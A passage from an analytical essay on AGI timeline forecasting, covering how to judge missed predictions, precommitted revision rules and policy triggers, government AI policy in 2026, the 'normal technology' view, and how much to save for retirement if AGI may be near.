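The 2022 post allowed that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but one year was an extreme case then. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues said they expect automated AI research in 2027, which is also well past Greenblatt's 25% threshold. Anyone who accepts their forecast can no longer use either argument to justify leaving a plan alone. The post's author also promised to reconsider if someone showed that realistic differences in dates lead to substantially different policies. Jurkovic's advice to drop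 plans that will take more than a year is an example.

Timeline research can be useful even before it changes anyone's plan. Forecasters who have built a model know which facts to watch and can revise their forecasts quickly when those facts change. That is how the AI Futures Project could see at once that METR's November report was a major surprise. People who share a model can also agree on what new evidence means even if they disagree about the model's inputs.

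People can respond badly to an accurate forecast if they all respond in the same way. Suppose every funder concludes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and supports only projects that will produce results by then. Slower projects would get no money, although the first million dollars spent on them might do more good than the last million spent on fast ones. Before changing plans, a funder needs to know how other funders have reacted.

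### How much a quiet year proves

When a forecast date passes without AGI, the strength of the evidence against the forecaster depends on how likely they had said that outcome was. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of what happened according to one view divided by its probability according to another.

Ord's essay for Forethought supplies the numbers for an example. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and so a 72% chance that the term would pass without it. Ord's own distribution gave about a 10% chance over the same three years, and a 90% chance of a quiet period. If nothing happens by January 2029, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.72, or 1.25 in Ord's favour. Someone who had thought the two distributions equally likely to be right would now give Ord's a 56% chance. (This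 ignores the small difference between their milestones.)

A miss would count much more against a narrow forecast. If someone had been 90% sure that AGI would arrive by January 2029, the likelihood ratio against them would be 9, and an observer who started out neutral should then be 90% confident in Ord's view.

The November 2026 forecasts were riskier than Kokotajlo's earlier curve. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, the miss will favour a sceptic who had given it 5% by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.7. Observers should then trust the forecasters less, but one such miss wouldn't show that their method was wrong.

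Repeated misses count for much more than a single miss, because the ratios multiply. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical blog post from late 2025, compares AGI forecasters with Elon Musk, who predicted for about seven years that Tesla's cars were roughly a year from full autonomy. Even if Musk had given each prediction only a 50% chance, against a sceptic's 5%, seven misses would favour the sceptic by about 90 to 1.

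The post warns against pushing a date back every year without rethinking the reasons for it, and against reinterpreting a failed prediction as a success. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and several other companies, and then, when pressed, that it was true of many teams but not everywhere.

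But a forecaster's date can slip without either kind of mistake. Once a period has passed without AGI, the forecaster has to spread its probability over later dates. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, a presidential term without AGI would raise the chance of arrival in the next term from 35% to 49%. It would also move the median from 2030 to early 2033, even though Kokotajlo would have learned only that AGI had not yet arrived.

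The direction of revisions over several years is more informative. In mid-2025 Kokotajlo reported that their timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year. AI Futures Project then reported that their median for the Automated Coder had moved more than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026. Revisions in both directions are what one would expect from someone following the evidence, and they weaken the sceptical post's complaint, made before the 2026 revisions, that AGI forecasters kept pushing their dates back.

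New evidence can also leave a forecaster less certain. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project said a year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that slow progress could increase it. If AGI looks further away, the probability spreads over more years, and computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly in those later years.

A plan may still be justified after a missed forecast if the remaining chance of transformative AI is high enough. One reader replied to the sceptical post that a 10% chance this decade would be enough to justify the effective altruism movement's work on it. Another objected that the money might do more good elsewhere, such as on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and that some strategies for making AI safe could themselves be harmful. Deciding whether a 10% chance justifies the work therefore requires comparing it with the alternatives.

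### A date for reconsidering

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a blog post from mid-2025, proposed that people worried about AI pause and seriously reconsider their focus on catastrophe if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically the same as in 2025. The author compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The investor gives the order in advance because it may be hard to admit a mistake later.

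The author suspected that some of the alarm about AI came from emotional distress with other causes. If so, those people would keep feeling that disaster was imminent whatever happened, and keep finding reasons to carry on as before. The author thought that frightening people into action might work in a short emergency but would exhaust them over decades.

Several critics sympathised with these concerns but thought 2028 was too early. One said the date made no sense for about 80% of registered predictions, because most people with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2032–2037. Even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028. The author conceded that the post had not engaged with people's actual predictions, but maintained that its main point stood.

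Another critic noted that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. A third thought the proposal had the order backwards, and that unless the end is less than two years away, most people should take things easier now and work hardest as it gets closer.

The critic suggested using 2032 or 2034 instead, expecting growth in computing power to slow substantially around 2030. AI companies improve their systems largely by using more computing power each year, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, later progress will probably be slower, which would be a good reason to lengthen timelines. Earlier signs may come by 2027 or 2028, when people will be able to see whether companies are committing to much larger data centres and whether their revenues are growing fast enough to support the investment.

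The proposal also depends on a comparison that its author could not define precisely. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) reported that by April 2026 AI systems could complete some software projects that would take a person months. January 2028 is therefore unlikely to feel like mid-2025, even if AGI is still decades away. Without an agreed test, worried and sceptical people could both decide that events had proved them right.

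### Missed dates and public credibility

Ord expects some forecasters to lose credibility in 2027, whatever probabilities they gave. A huge number of people have heard of *AI 2027*, and many will treat the year in its title as a deadline. Forecasters may name a year as their median estimate, but Ord thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

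The choice of 2027 depended partly on when the scenario was written. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median later moved to 2028. In the discussion of Ord's essay for Forethought, one of the scenario's authors said that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that the others still considered 2027 plausible.

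Another participant thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have been wiser, because many people will dismiss the forecasters once 2027 has passed. But someone who sees a serious risk of AGI arriving much sooner than the public expects has a reason to warn people, even if the chance is below 50%. A forecaster who names an early date gains influence if AGI comes early but loses some if it comes late, because people will remember the failed prediction.

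Better wording could reduce that harm. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another suggestion was for forecasters to give the dates by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of its arrival. But *Consider chilling out in 2028* doubts that most people can reason sensibly about a 10% chance of disaster. It says they tend to treat the disaster as something that either won't happen or certainly will.

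A forecast that misses the year can also be fairly accurate otherwise, and being a year late is a much smaller error than being wrong about the general course of events. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compared *AI 2027* with events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The scenario was wrong about some important things. AI had not become as prominent a public issue as predicted, at least on the survey the authors had chosen, and China's government did not appear to have consolidated the country's AI projects. The authors were assessing their own forecast, and the result depended on which measures they included.

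### Rules fixed in advance

A missed forecast is harder to explain away if the forecaster said beforehand what would change their mind. Kokotajlo does this by writing a detailed scenario and later estimating how fast reality is moving compared with it. In August, 75% of the scenario's pace implied that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and 60% implied early 2028.

Greenblatt set out a more explicit test in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt thought this about 6% likely and worked backwards to find what should happen first if Anthropic was right.

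| Date | Milestone if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI fully, or almost fully, automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully, or almost fully, automates AI research |

Greenblatt's own prediction for the end of 2026 was a speed-up of about 1.75x. Greenblatt said that if this proved right, Anthropic should admit its error, and Greenblatt would move to slightly later timelines. If the June milestone was met, Greenblatt would raise the chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027 to about 20%. The final test would come at the start of July 2027. Greenblatt added that if Anthropic had meant to give about a 50% chance, a single failure wouldn't prove much.

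By the summer of 2026, people who agreed on the rule could still disagree about whether its condition had been met, because the speed-up itself was in dispute. Anthropic's staff had put it at about 4 in an April survey, well past the June milestone. Kokotajlo's central estimate in August was 2, short of the milestone. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, a broader category than engineering.

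Some of the most important evidence also fell outside the rules. In April, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. The main surprise was how well AI handled very large software tasks when it could check its own work with little effort. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about 4 times as long as those it could manage in METR's standard tests, but the figure looked closer to 20 times. Redwood Research published the revision with an acknowledgement that the earlier prediction had been wrong.

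Governments could use similar rules to decide when a policy takes effect. For example, a law might require outside inspectors at AI companies once AI speeds up research by a certain amount. The trigger has to come early enough for the policy to work. Suppose inspectors need 18 months to start work and must be ready before the Automated Coder arrives. On Kokotajlo's central guesses, the trigger would have to be a speed-up of about 2.6. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would have to be about 1.5, which Kokotajlo's estimate suggests the companies have already passed.

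The disagreement over the current speed-up would be a serious problem for such a law. A trigger of 2.6 lies between Kokotajlo's estimate and the one from Anthropic's staff, so a company and its regulator could each find a figure to support their case. The law would need to specify who measures the speed-up and how, and give them access to the company's internal data.

A trigger might also fail to go off in time. Greenblatt noted that if one large algorithmic advance leads very quickly to powerful AI, nobody may have good reason to expect it within two years until it is basically too late. People who think this is likely should argue for preparations because of the risk itself, without waiting for forecasts to shorten.

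The 2022 post on timeline research uses David Collingridge's dilemma to suggest how to prepare without a reliable warning. People who try to control a technology early know too little about it, but if they wait, it becomes harder to change. Collingridge's solution was to start with reversible measures and revise them as people learn more. A government could train inspectors and agree on measurements now, and hold off on costlier steps, such as halting a training run, until a set trigger is met. If AGI then proved to be decades away, the government could cut back the inspection programme.

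## The argument that present policies need little change if AGI is near

Some people who expect AGI soon see little need for governments to change their policies before it arrives, such as by training inspectors and agreeing on triggers. Some of them think AGI will solve problems such as public debt and climate change before slow reforms can. Some think new laws would take effect too late, so governments can only use the powers they already have. Others think AGI will change society too slowly to call for anything drastic, or that good policies are the same whenever it comes.

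Some of these reasons conflict, so together they don't make a stronger case. If AGI will take decades to change the economy, it won't pay off the national debt in ten years, and legislators will have time to pass new laws.

### AGI will solve the problem first

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. An alignment researcher at a leading AI company has argued that if AI pushed growth well above that rate, many hard choices would disappear, such as whether to cut the deficit or keep benefits. The United States could then afford Scandinavian levels of social services.

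The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a government owes a full year's national income, pays 2% interest after inflation, and spends 3% of national income more than it collects in taxes, not counting interest. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the debt rises relative to national income by 3 percentage points a year. If it grows by 10%, the debt falls by about 4 points a year. But fast growth would probably raise interest rates too. If the government had to refinance the whole debt at 8%, the debt would rise by about 1 point a year even with 10% growth.

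Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar argument about climate change at a conference in Washington in October 2024. He said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back to save energy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also thinks advanced AI could bring immense benefits for health and the environment. But in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says those benefits depend on people learning to control AI and coordinating well enough to stop anyone from abusing it.

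#### A reform that AGI might make pointless

Suppose a reform costs 1 unit now and returns 4 units in ten years, unless AGI has made it pointless by then. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years and a 60% chance that it then solves the problem the reform addresses, the reform has a 30% chance of being pointless. Its expected return is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8 units, still nearly three times its cost. Its yearly return falls from about 15% to 11%.

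The reform stops being worthwhile only when the chance that AGI makes it pointless passes 75%. If AGI were certain to arrive within the decade and had a 60% chance of solving the problem, the reform would still be worthwhile because it would return 1.6 units.

To justify skipping the reform, a government also has to believe that the people the reform would have helped will share in the gains from AGI. Suppose the government is 90% sure that AGI will come in time, 90% sure that it will then solve the problem, and 90% sure that those people will then benefit. The chance that they will need the reform is still 27%, so its expected return is 1.08 units, slightly more than its cost.

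Reforms with low returns are harder to justify. If a reform costs 1 unit and has a 30% chance of being pointless, it has to return more than 1.43 units in ten years to be worth doing. The prospect of near-term AGI is therefore a good reason to drop some marginal long-term projects.

A government could also postpone the reform and pay for it later if AGI hasn't solved the problem. Acting now gains 1.8 units on average, after subtracting the cost. Waiting gives a 30% chance of avoiding the cost, but a late reform will usually do less good. Waiting is the better choice only if the late reform would still provide more than about 3.6 of the original 4 units of benefit. Few delays lose so little of the benefit. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit in the meantime, for example, will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

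AGI could also make the reform pointless by causing a catastrophe. If catastrophe accounts for half of the cases in which AGI arrives without solving the problem, the expected return falls from 2.8 to 2.4 units. If someone is almost certain that AGI will arrive within the decade and either solve the problem or cause a catastrophe, they have a reason to skip the reform, but they also have a very strong reason to want new policies on AI.

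#### Who would share the gains

The researcher who expects deficits to disappear also thinks the outcome will depend more on politics than on economics. If AI strengthens authoritarian governments, it could benefit a few people and leave the vast majority worse off. A critic in the same discussion noted that average wages may have taken up to a century to recover after some earlier inventions, such as the industrial loom. Even a decade of lower living standards would be a reason to strengthen unemployment insurance before AGI arrives.

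American experience gives little reason to expect the gains to spread automatically. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the country had never been good at protecting displaced workers (Klein 2025, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*). Klein wanted to see at least some ideas "on the shelf" in case the disruption was severe.

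Some reforms become more valuable if AGI is near. Klein's example is drug testing. If AI proposes many more promising drugs, the slow system of clinical trials will limit how many reach patients. If reforming that system produced 4 units of benefit without AGI and 12 with it, a 50% chance of AGI would raise the expected benefit to 8.

Waiting for AGI can also be an excuse for neglecting AI that already exists. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises governments for failing to act while current systems profoundly affect people's lives. If a faulty automated system denies someone a benefit this year, a future solution to climate change or debt would not compensate them.

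### New policies will take effect too late

Passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it can take years, so someone who expects AGI in two years might advise a government to make the best use of its existing powers instead of pursuing new laws.

Existing arrangements can achieve quite a lot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models before release if companies agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, supports a proposal for companies to share models that have important new abilities with the government a few weeks before release, so that it could look for threats and organise a response without new legislation.

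Bengio draws the opposite conclusion from the slow pace of lawmaking. He argues that because laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, governments should start before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, makes a similar case for building up the government's ability to oversee AI. Its paper *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that uncertainty makes delay tempting, but warns that "delay carries its own risks".

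It is also uncertain whether a law would come too late. On the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a law that took effect at the start of 2028 would still have a 35–65% chance of coming before AI could automate all white-collar work. It could also help after that, because people will make many important decisions about how to use AGI once they have it.

#### What officials who expected AGI soon did

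Buchanan told Klein that extremely capable AI, something like AGI, would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. The Biden administration had nevertheless adopted few binding rules for AI companies. It required the top few developers to share the results of their safety tests, a requirement that some chief executives estimated would take one employee a day to meet. It also founded the AI Safety Institute, which worked with companies voluntarily and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

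The administration did more to strengthen America's position. It restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that offered AI companies help protecting their technology. In his last week or so in office, he issued an executive order that sped up permits for data centres and the power they need.

Officials consulted economists about jobs but proposed nothing substantial. Buchanan said any serious response would have required Congress, which was "not in the cards", so the work remained "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises. Even if Congress won't act this year, officials can draft a bill for when it will.

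Officials did not expect AGI while they were in office, and they saw their work as a foundation for the next administration, so this record doesn't show that they considered existing policies adequate. Buchanan also thought the government was too slow at adopting new technology and working across agencies. Biden had created Buchanan's job because he wanted AI policy to move faster than government usually does.

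#### Existing powers in the summer of 2026

The Trump administration soon showed how much a government can do without a new law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking alarmed officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the repair of software flaws.

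Within 60 days, agencies also had to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order expressly ruled out using this part to create a licensing requirement.

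Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related public model, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. It forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it could not release the model broadly until the administration approved in July.

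The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amounted to licensing. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to see it.

The existing powers removed a model from the market within ten days of an executive order, which a law could hardly have done. But companies could not tell what standard their models had to meet, and the public could not tell whether the government was treating competitors equally. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed a lack of preparation. He told *Politico*, as PYMNTS reported, that the government had not hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

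Khan and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, are political opponents of the administration. But a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank more sympathetic to the technology industry, reached a similar conclusion. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an earlier warning that the order would create an involuntary approval system, and judges that the events of June proved that warning correct.

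Critics also disagree about the remedy. The James Madison Institute fears that any future administration could abuse a regulatory choke point for political ends. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review. Soon after the June order, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it contained most of what a workable system needs but should have been mandatory. A legal analysis in Just Security explains that the president could not have imposed licensing through the order without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

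The episode therefore undermines the claim that only existing tools matter. Officials had the power to stop a release, but they lacked a public standard, enough experts and a clear way for companies to appeal. A government can start preparing all of these before it knows when AGI will arrive, and it can start on some of them within months.

### AGI will change society slowly

At a conference in December 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner and matter much less than most people expect. He expected life to go on mostly as before, and superintelligence to come long after AGI. If he is right, AGI's early arrival would not be a reason to rush policy changes.

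Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, made a much fuller argument for slow change in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. They still consider it important, and put electricity and the internet in the same category.

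Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces better AI methods, such as a new language model. *Innovation* turns a method into a useful product. People and companies then have to *adopt* the product. *Diffusion* follows as its use spreads through society, which may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation. A new model might take months to build, while the later stages take decades. The two expect benefits and harms to come mainly from the use of AI, so they think their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

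Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors and generators did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they trained and managed workers.

The need for safety slows diffusion further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of development because each round of learning on real roads can hurt people.

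Even willing users take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and AI can do far more today. Still, according to a later review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the two authors see generative AI as mostly invention, with some innovation and very little diffusion.

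Narayanan and Kapoor don't base this view on disappointing AI progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that many readers had moved towards their position after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They thought a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the argument to particular jobs. *At a glance*, which lists their essays, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. Another, from August, used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

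#### Where diffusion may be fast

Some organisations can skip much of the slow process of adapting to AI. Klein expects new companies to organise themselves around AI from the start, perhaps with one person overseeing seven AI systems. They could take business from older companies that are slow to adapt. Klein also suggests that unemployment among marketing graduates might triple even if most of the economy changed little, in which case the increase might not show up in an average for the whole economy.

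AI companies are an even more important exception, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that automation would raise each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. METR's November report on Anthropic is evidence that something like this has begun. The report is newer than the August case studies and covers a company's own research.

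Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still expect hospitals and factories to change slowly. But that reply depends on their claim that harm comes mainly from deployment. If a company lost control of an AI system it was using only for its own research, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

The two authors make an important concession about deliberate misuse. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), an essay on whether AI is normal. He agreed with them about jobs, since American unemployment was below 5% and growth was about average, but he was much more worried about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

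Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, treats jobs and misuse separately. Jobs will change gradually because AI diffuses slowly, but an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't justify a government delaying its defences.

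Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also describes what they consider the median outcome, and they don't put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could accept their median and still want precautions against faster change. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to some precautions, because they think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A policymaker has to weigh that harm against the chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, which is hard without an estimate of that chance.

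### Good policies are the same on any date

The OpenAI employee who doubted the value of timeline research in 2022 thought most of the necessary work was the same on any realistic timeline. Buchanan made a similar claim about one policy, calling chip export controls "robustly good" because they could gain time early. A government can adopt such policies without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

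Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. To protect computer systems, they recommend paying people to find and report flaws, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. To reduce the risk of biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biological materials more carefully and tracking dangerous materials more closely. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

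They contrast resilience with attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation was expensive but at least partly enforceable, because weapons require enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download were only months behind the most advanced ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government might have to license new models, ban the release of downloadable ones and eventually control what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort.

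Even so, a policy that would be good whenever AGI arrives may not be in place yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". People who disagree about how normal a technology AI is have agreed on transparency and auditing requirements and on legal protection for safety researchers, but as of May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on these measures. Anyone who accepts their advice should therefore want many new policies.

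The date also affects how much to spend and how fast to move. Suppose a programme to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks would prevent 5 units of harm if it were ready in time. It costs 1 unit and takes five years at the normal pace, or costs 2 units and takes two years if rushed. The extra unit is worth spending if the danger has more than a 20% chance of arriving between the second year and the fifth. Two governments that agree on the programme could still choose different versions because they expect the danger at different times.

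The value of temporary restrictions also depends on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limiting access to an advanced model might give defenders a few months. That delay could prevent a great deal of harm if defenders need only three months to repair the flaws the model can find, but it will achieve little if they need three years or do nothing with the time.

### Whether a near date calls for faster change

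Klein was frustrated that people would predict perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years and then be vague about what to do. Buchanan answered that it was consistent to expect AGI soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Officials should understand what a policy would do before adopting it.

A reader who discussed *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* online found this response absurd. The reader argued that if AI companies were about to upset the balance of power, the government should be nationalising them or banning their work. The reader doubted that AGI was so close, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified decisive action.

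The reader is right that a modest probability can justify a policy with serious downsides when the possible loss is enormous. But that doesn't settle which such policy a government should choose. Nationalisation and a ban would have very different effects, and either could go badly. Nationalisation, for example, would put a single government in control of the technology. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* raised the same difficulty after the interview, asking what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously.

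Safety rules have helped some technologies and may have stifled others. Buchanan's example was the early American railway. Frequent crashes put people off travelling by train until air brakes, better signals and standard track made it safer, which also allowed the network to grow. Klein replied with the example of nuclear power. Accidents that mostly killed few people frightened the public, and supporters of nuclear power believe the resulting regulation largely strangled the industry. A government may write better rules calmly before an accident than in a panic after one, but it has less time to do so if AGI is near.

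On 30 November 2026 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In the statement, published by his office, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Burnham has indicated that a dedicated British AI law should come after these international principles, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September.

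Burnham's warning implies that Britain should act sooner than this timetable allows. If Lifland and colleagues are right, automated AI research will arrive while countries are still negotiating the compact. If Britain waits for the agreement before passing its law, the law could easily come after the tipping point Burnham described. Britain could reduce that risk by drafting the law and hiring inspectors during the negotiations, then adjusting the details once countries agree.

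## Saving, study and careers when AGI may be near

In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to bother saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, because "it won't matter". According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and robots eventually to outnumber people. He thinks productivity would then rise so much that everyone could have whatever they wanted, regardless of their wages or savings. He admitted to being more optimistic than most people.

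The economist Allison Schrager replied that month in a Bloomberg column, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026). In one of Schrager's scenarios, AI does about as much for growth as railways and electricity did, and rising share prices don't make up for what people failed to save. In another, AI speeds up innovation itself. People may then live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for, and human carers will probably cost more. In a third, AI disappoints investors, shares fall for years and the government has less money for benefits. Schrager agrees that savings would be useless if AI killed everyone, but thinks this is too unlikely to guide anyone's retirement plans.

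The future Musk describes differs somewhat from all of these, because in it people who own nothing still receive a generous income. That would require someone to share the wealth as well as create it. Schrager's main point is that nobody knows which future will come, and people save to protect themselves against the bad ones. How much they should save then depends on how likely savings are to matter.

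### How much doubt should reduce saving

Suppose a person's life has two equal periods, work and retirement. They earn 1 unit while working, save a share *s* of it, and live on their savings in retirement. Let *q* be the probability that savings will still matter by then, because AI has neither made everyone rich nor killed everyone.

Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their well-being, which makes well-being a logarithm of spending. The person should then choose the *s* that maximises

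ln(1 − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*).

Saving slightly more costs 1/(1 − *s*) per unit now and brings an expected gain of *q*/*s* later. The best choice makes these equal, so

*s* = *q* / (1 + *q*).

The interest rate doesn't change this answer. A higher rate makes each unit saved worth more in retirement, but it also means the person needs to save fewer units, and under this assumption the two effects cancel exactly.

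| Chance that savings will matter | Two equal periods | Retirement half as long as work | Two equal periods, stronger dislike of hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 31% |

Saving falls by less than the probability does. When *q* drops from certainty to one fifth, the person in the simplest case still saves a third as much as before, because someone who had saved almost nothing would be desperately poor if savings turned out to matter. The person in the last column cuts saving even less, because halving their spending makes an extra unit of it four times as valuable, instead of twice as valuable as in the simplest case.

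A guaranteed pension makes it reasonable to cut saving further. If the pension pays a fifth of the person's working income, the best share of income to save is 40% when savings are certain to matter, 20% when *q* is one half, and zero when *q* is one fifth.

*q* can be higher than the chance that AGI won't arrive, because savings may still help if it does. Someone might be 90% sure of AGI before they retire but think that people with savings will still be better off in 40% of those cases. Their *q* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46, and in the simplest case they should save 32% of their income.

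Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at over 50% and hasn't paid into a retirement account for a decade. A *q* of one half would not normally justify saving nothing. But Soares still has an account from an earlier job at Google, and it works like the pension in the example. He may also think his chance of reaching retirement age is well below one half.

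AI could also make savings more important by ending careers early. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026) examines this possibility for workers aged 55 and over. Suppose someone expected to work for 40 years and be retired for 20, and would save a third of their income if savings were certain to matter. If they now expect to work for 30 years and be retired for 30, they should still save a third even if *q*, the probability that savings will matter, is only one half, because the shorter career exactly offsets the lower probability.

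### When wealth decides who benefits

The formula assumes that savings make no difference once AI has transformed the economy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes instead that how much AI labour people control depends on their wealth when transformative AI arrives, so people who expect it have a reason to save more.

In Maresca's model, all households start with the same wealth and the same timeline. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and the wages they used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Productivity then grows by 30% a year instead of 1.8%. The model leaves out catastrophe. A number λ sets how strongly a household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, and if λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more.

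When households don't compete for AI labour (λ = 0), they expect to be much richer and want to spend some of that wealth in advance, so they save less and run down what they own for the first 5–12 years. With λ at 1, they begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, depending on whose timeline Maresca uses, compared with about 3% with λ at 0.

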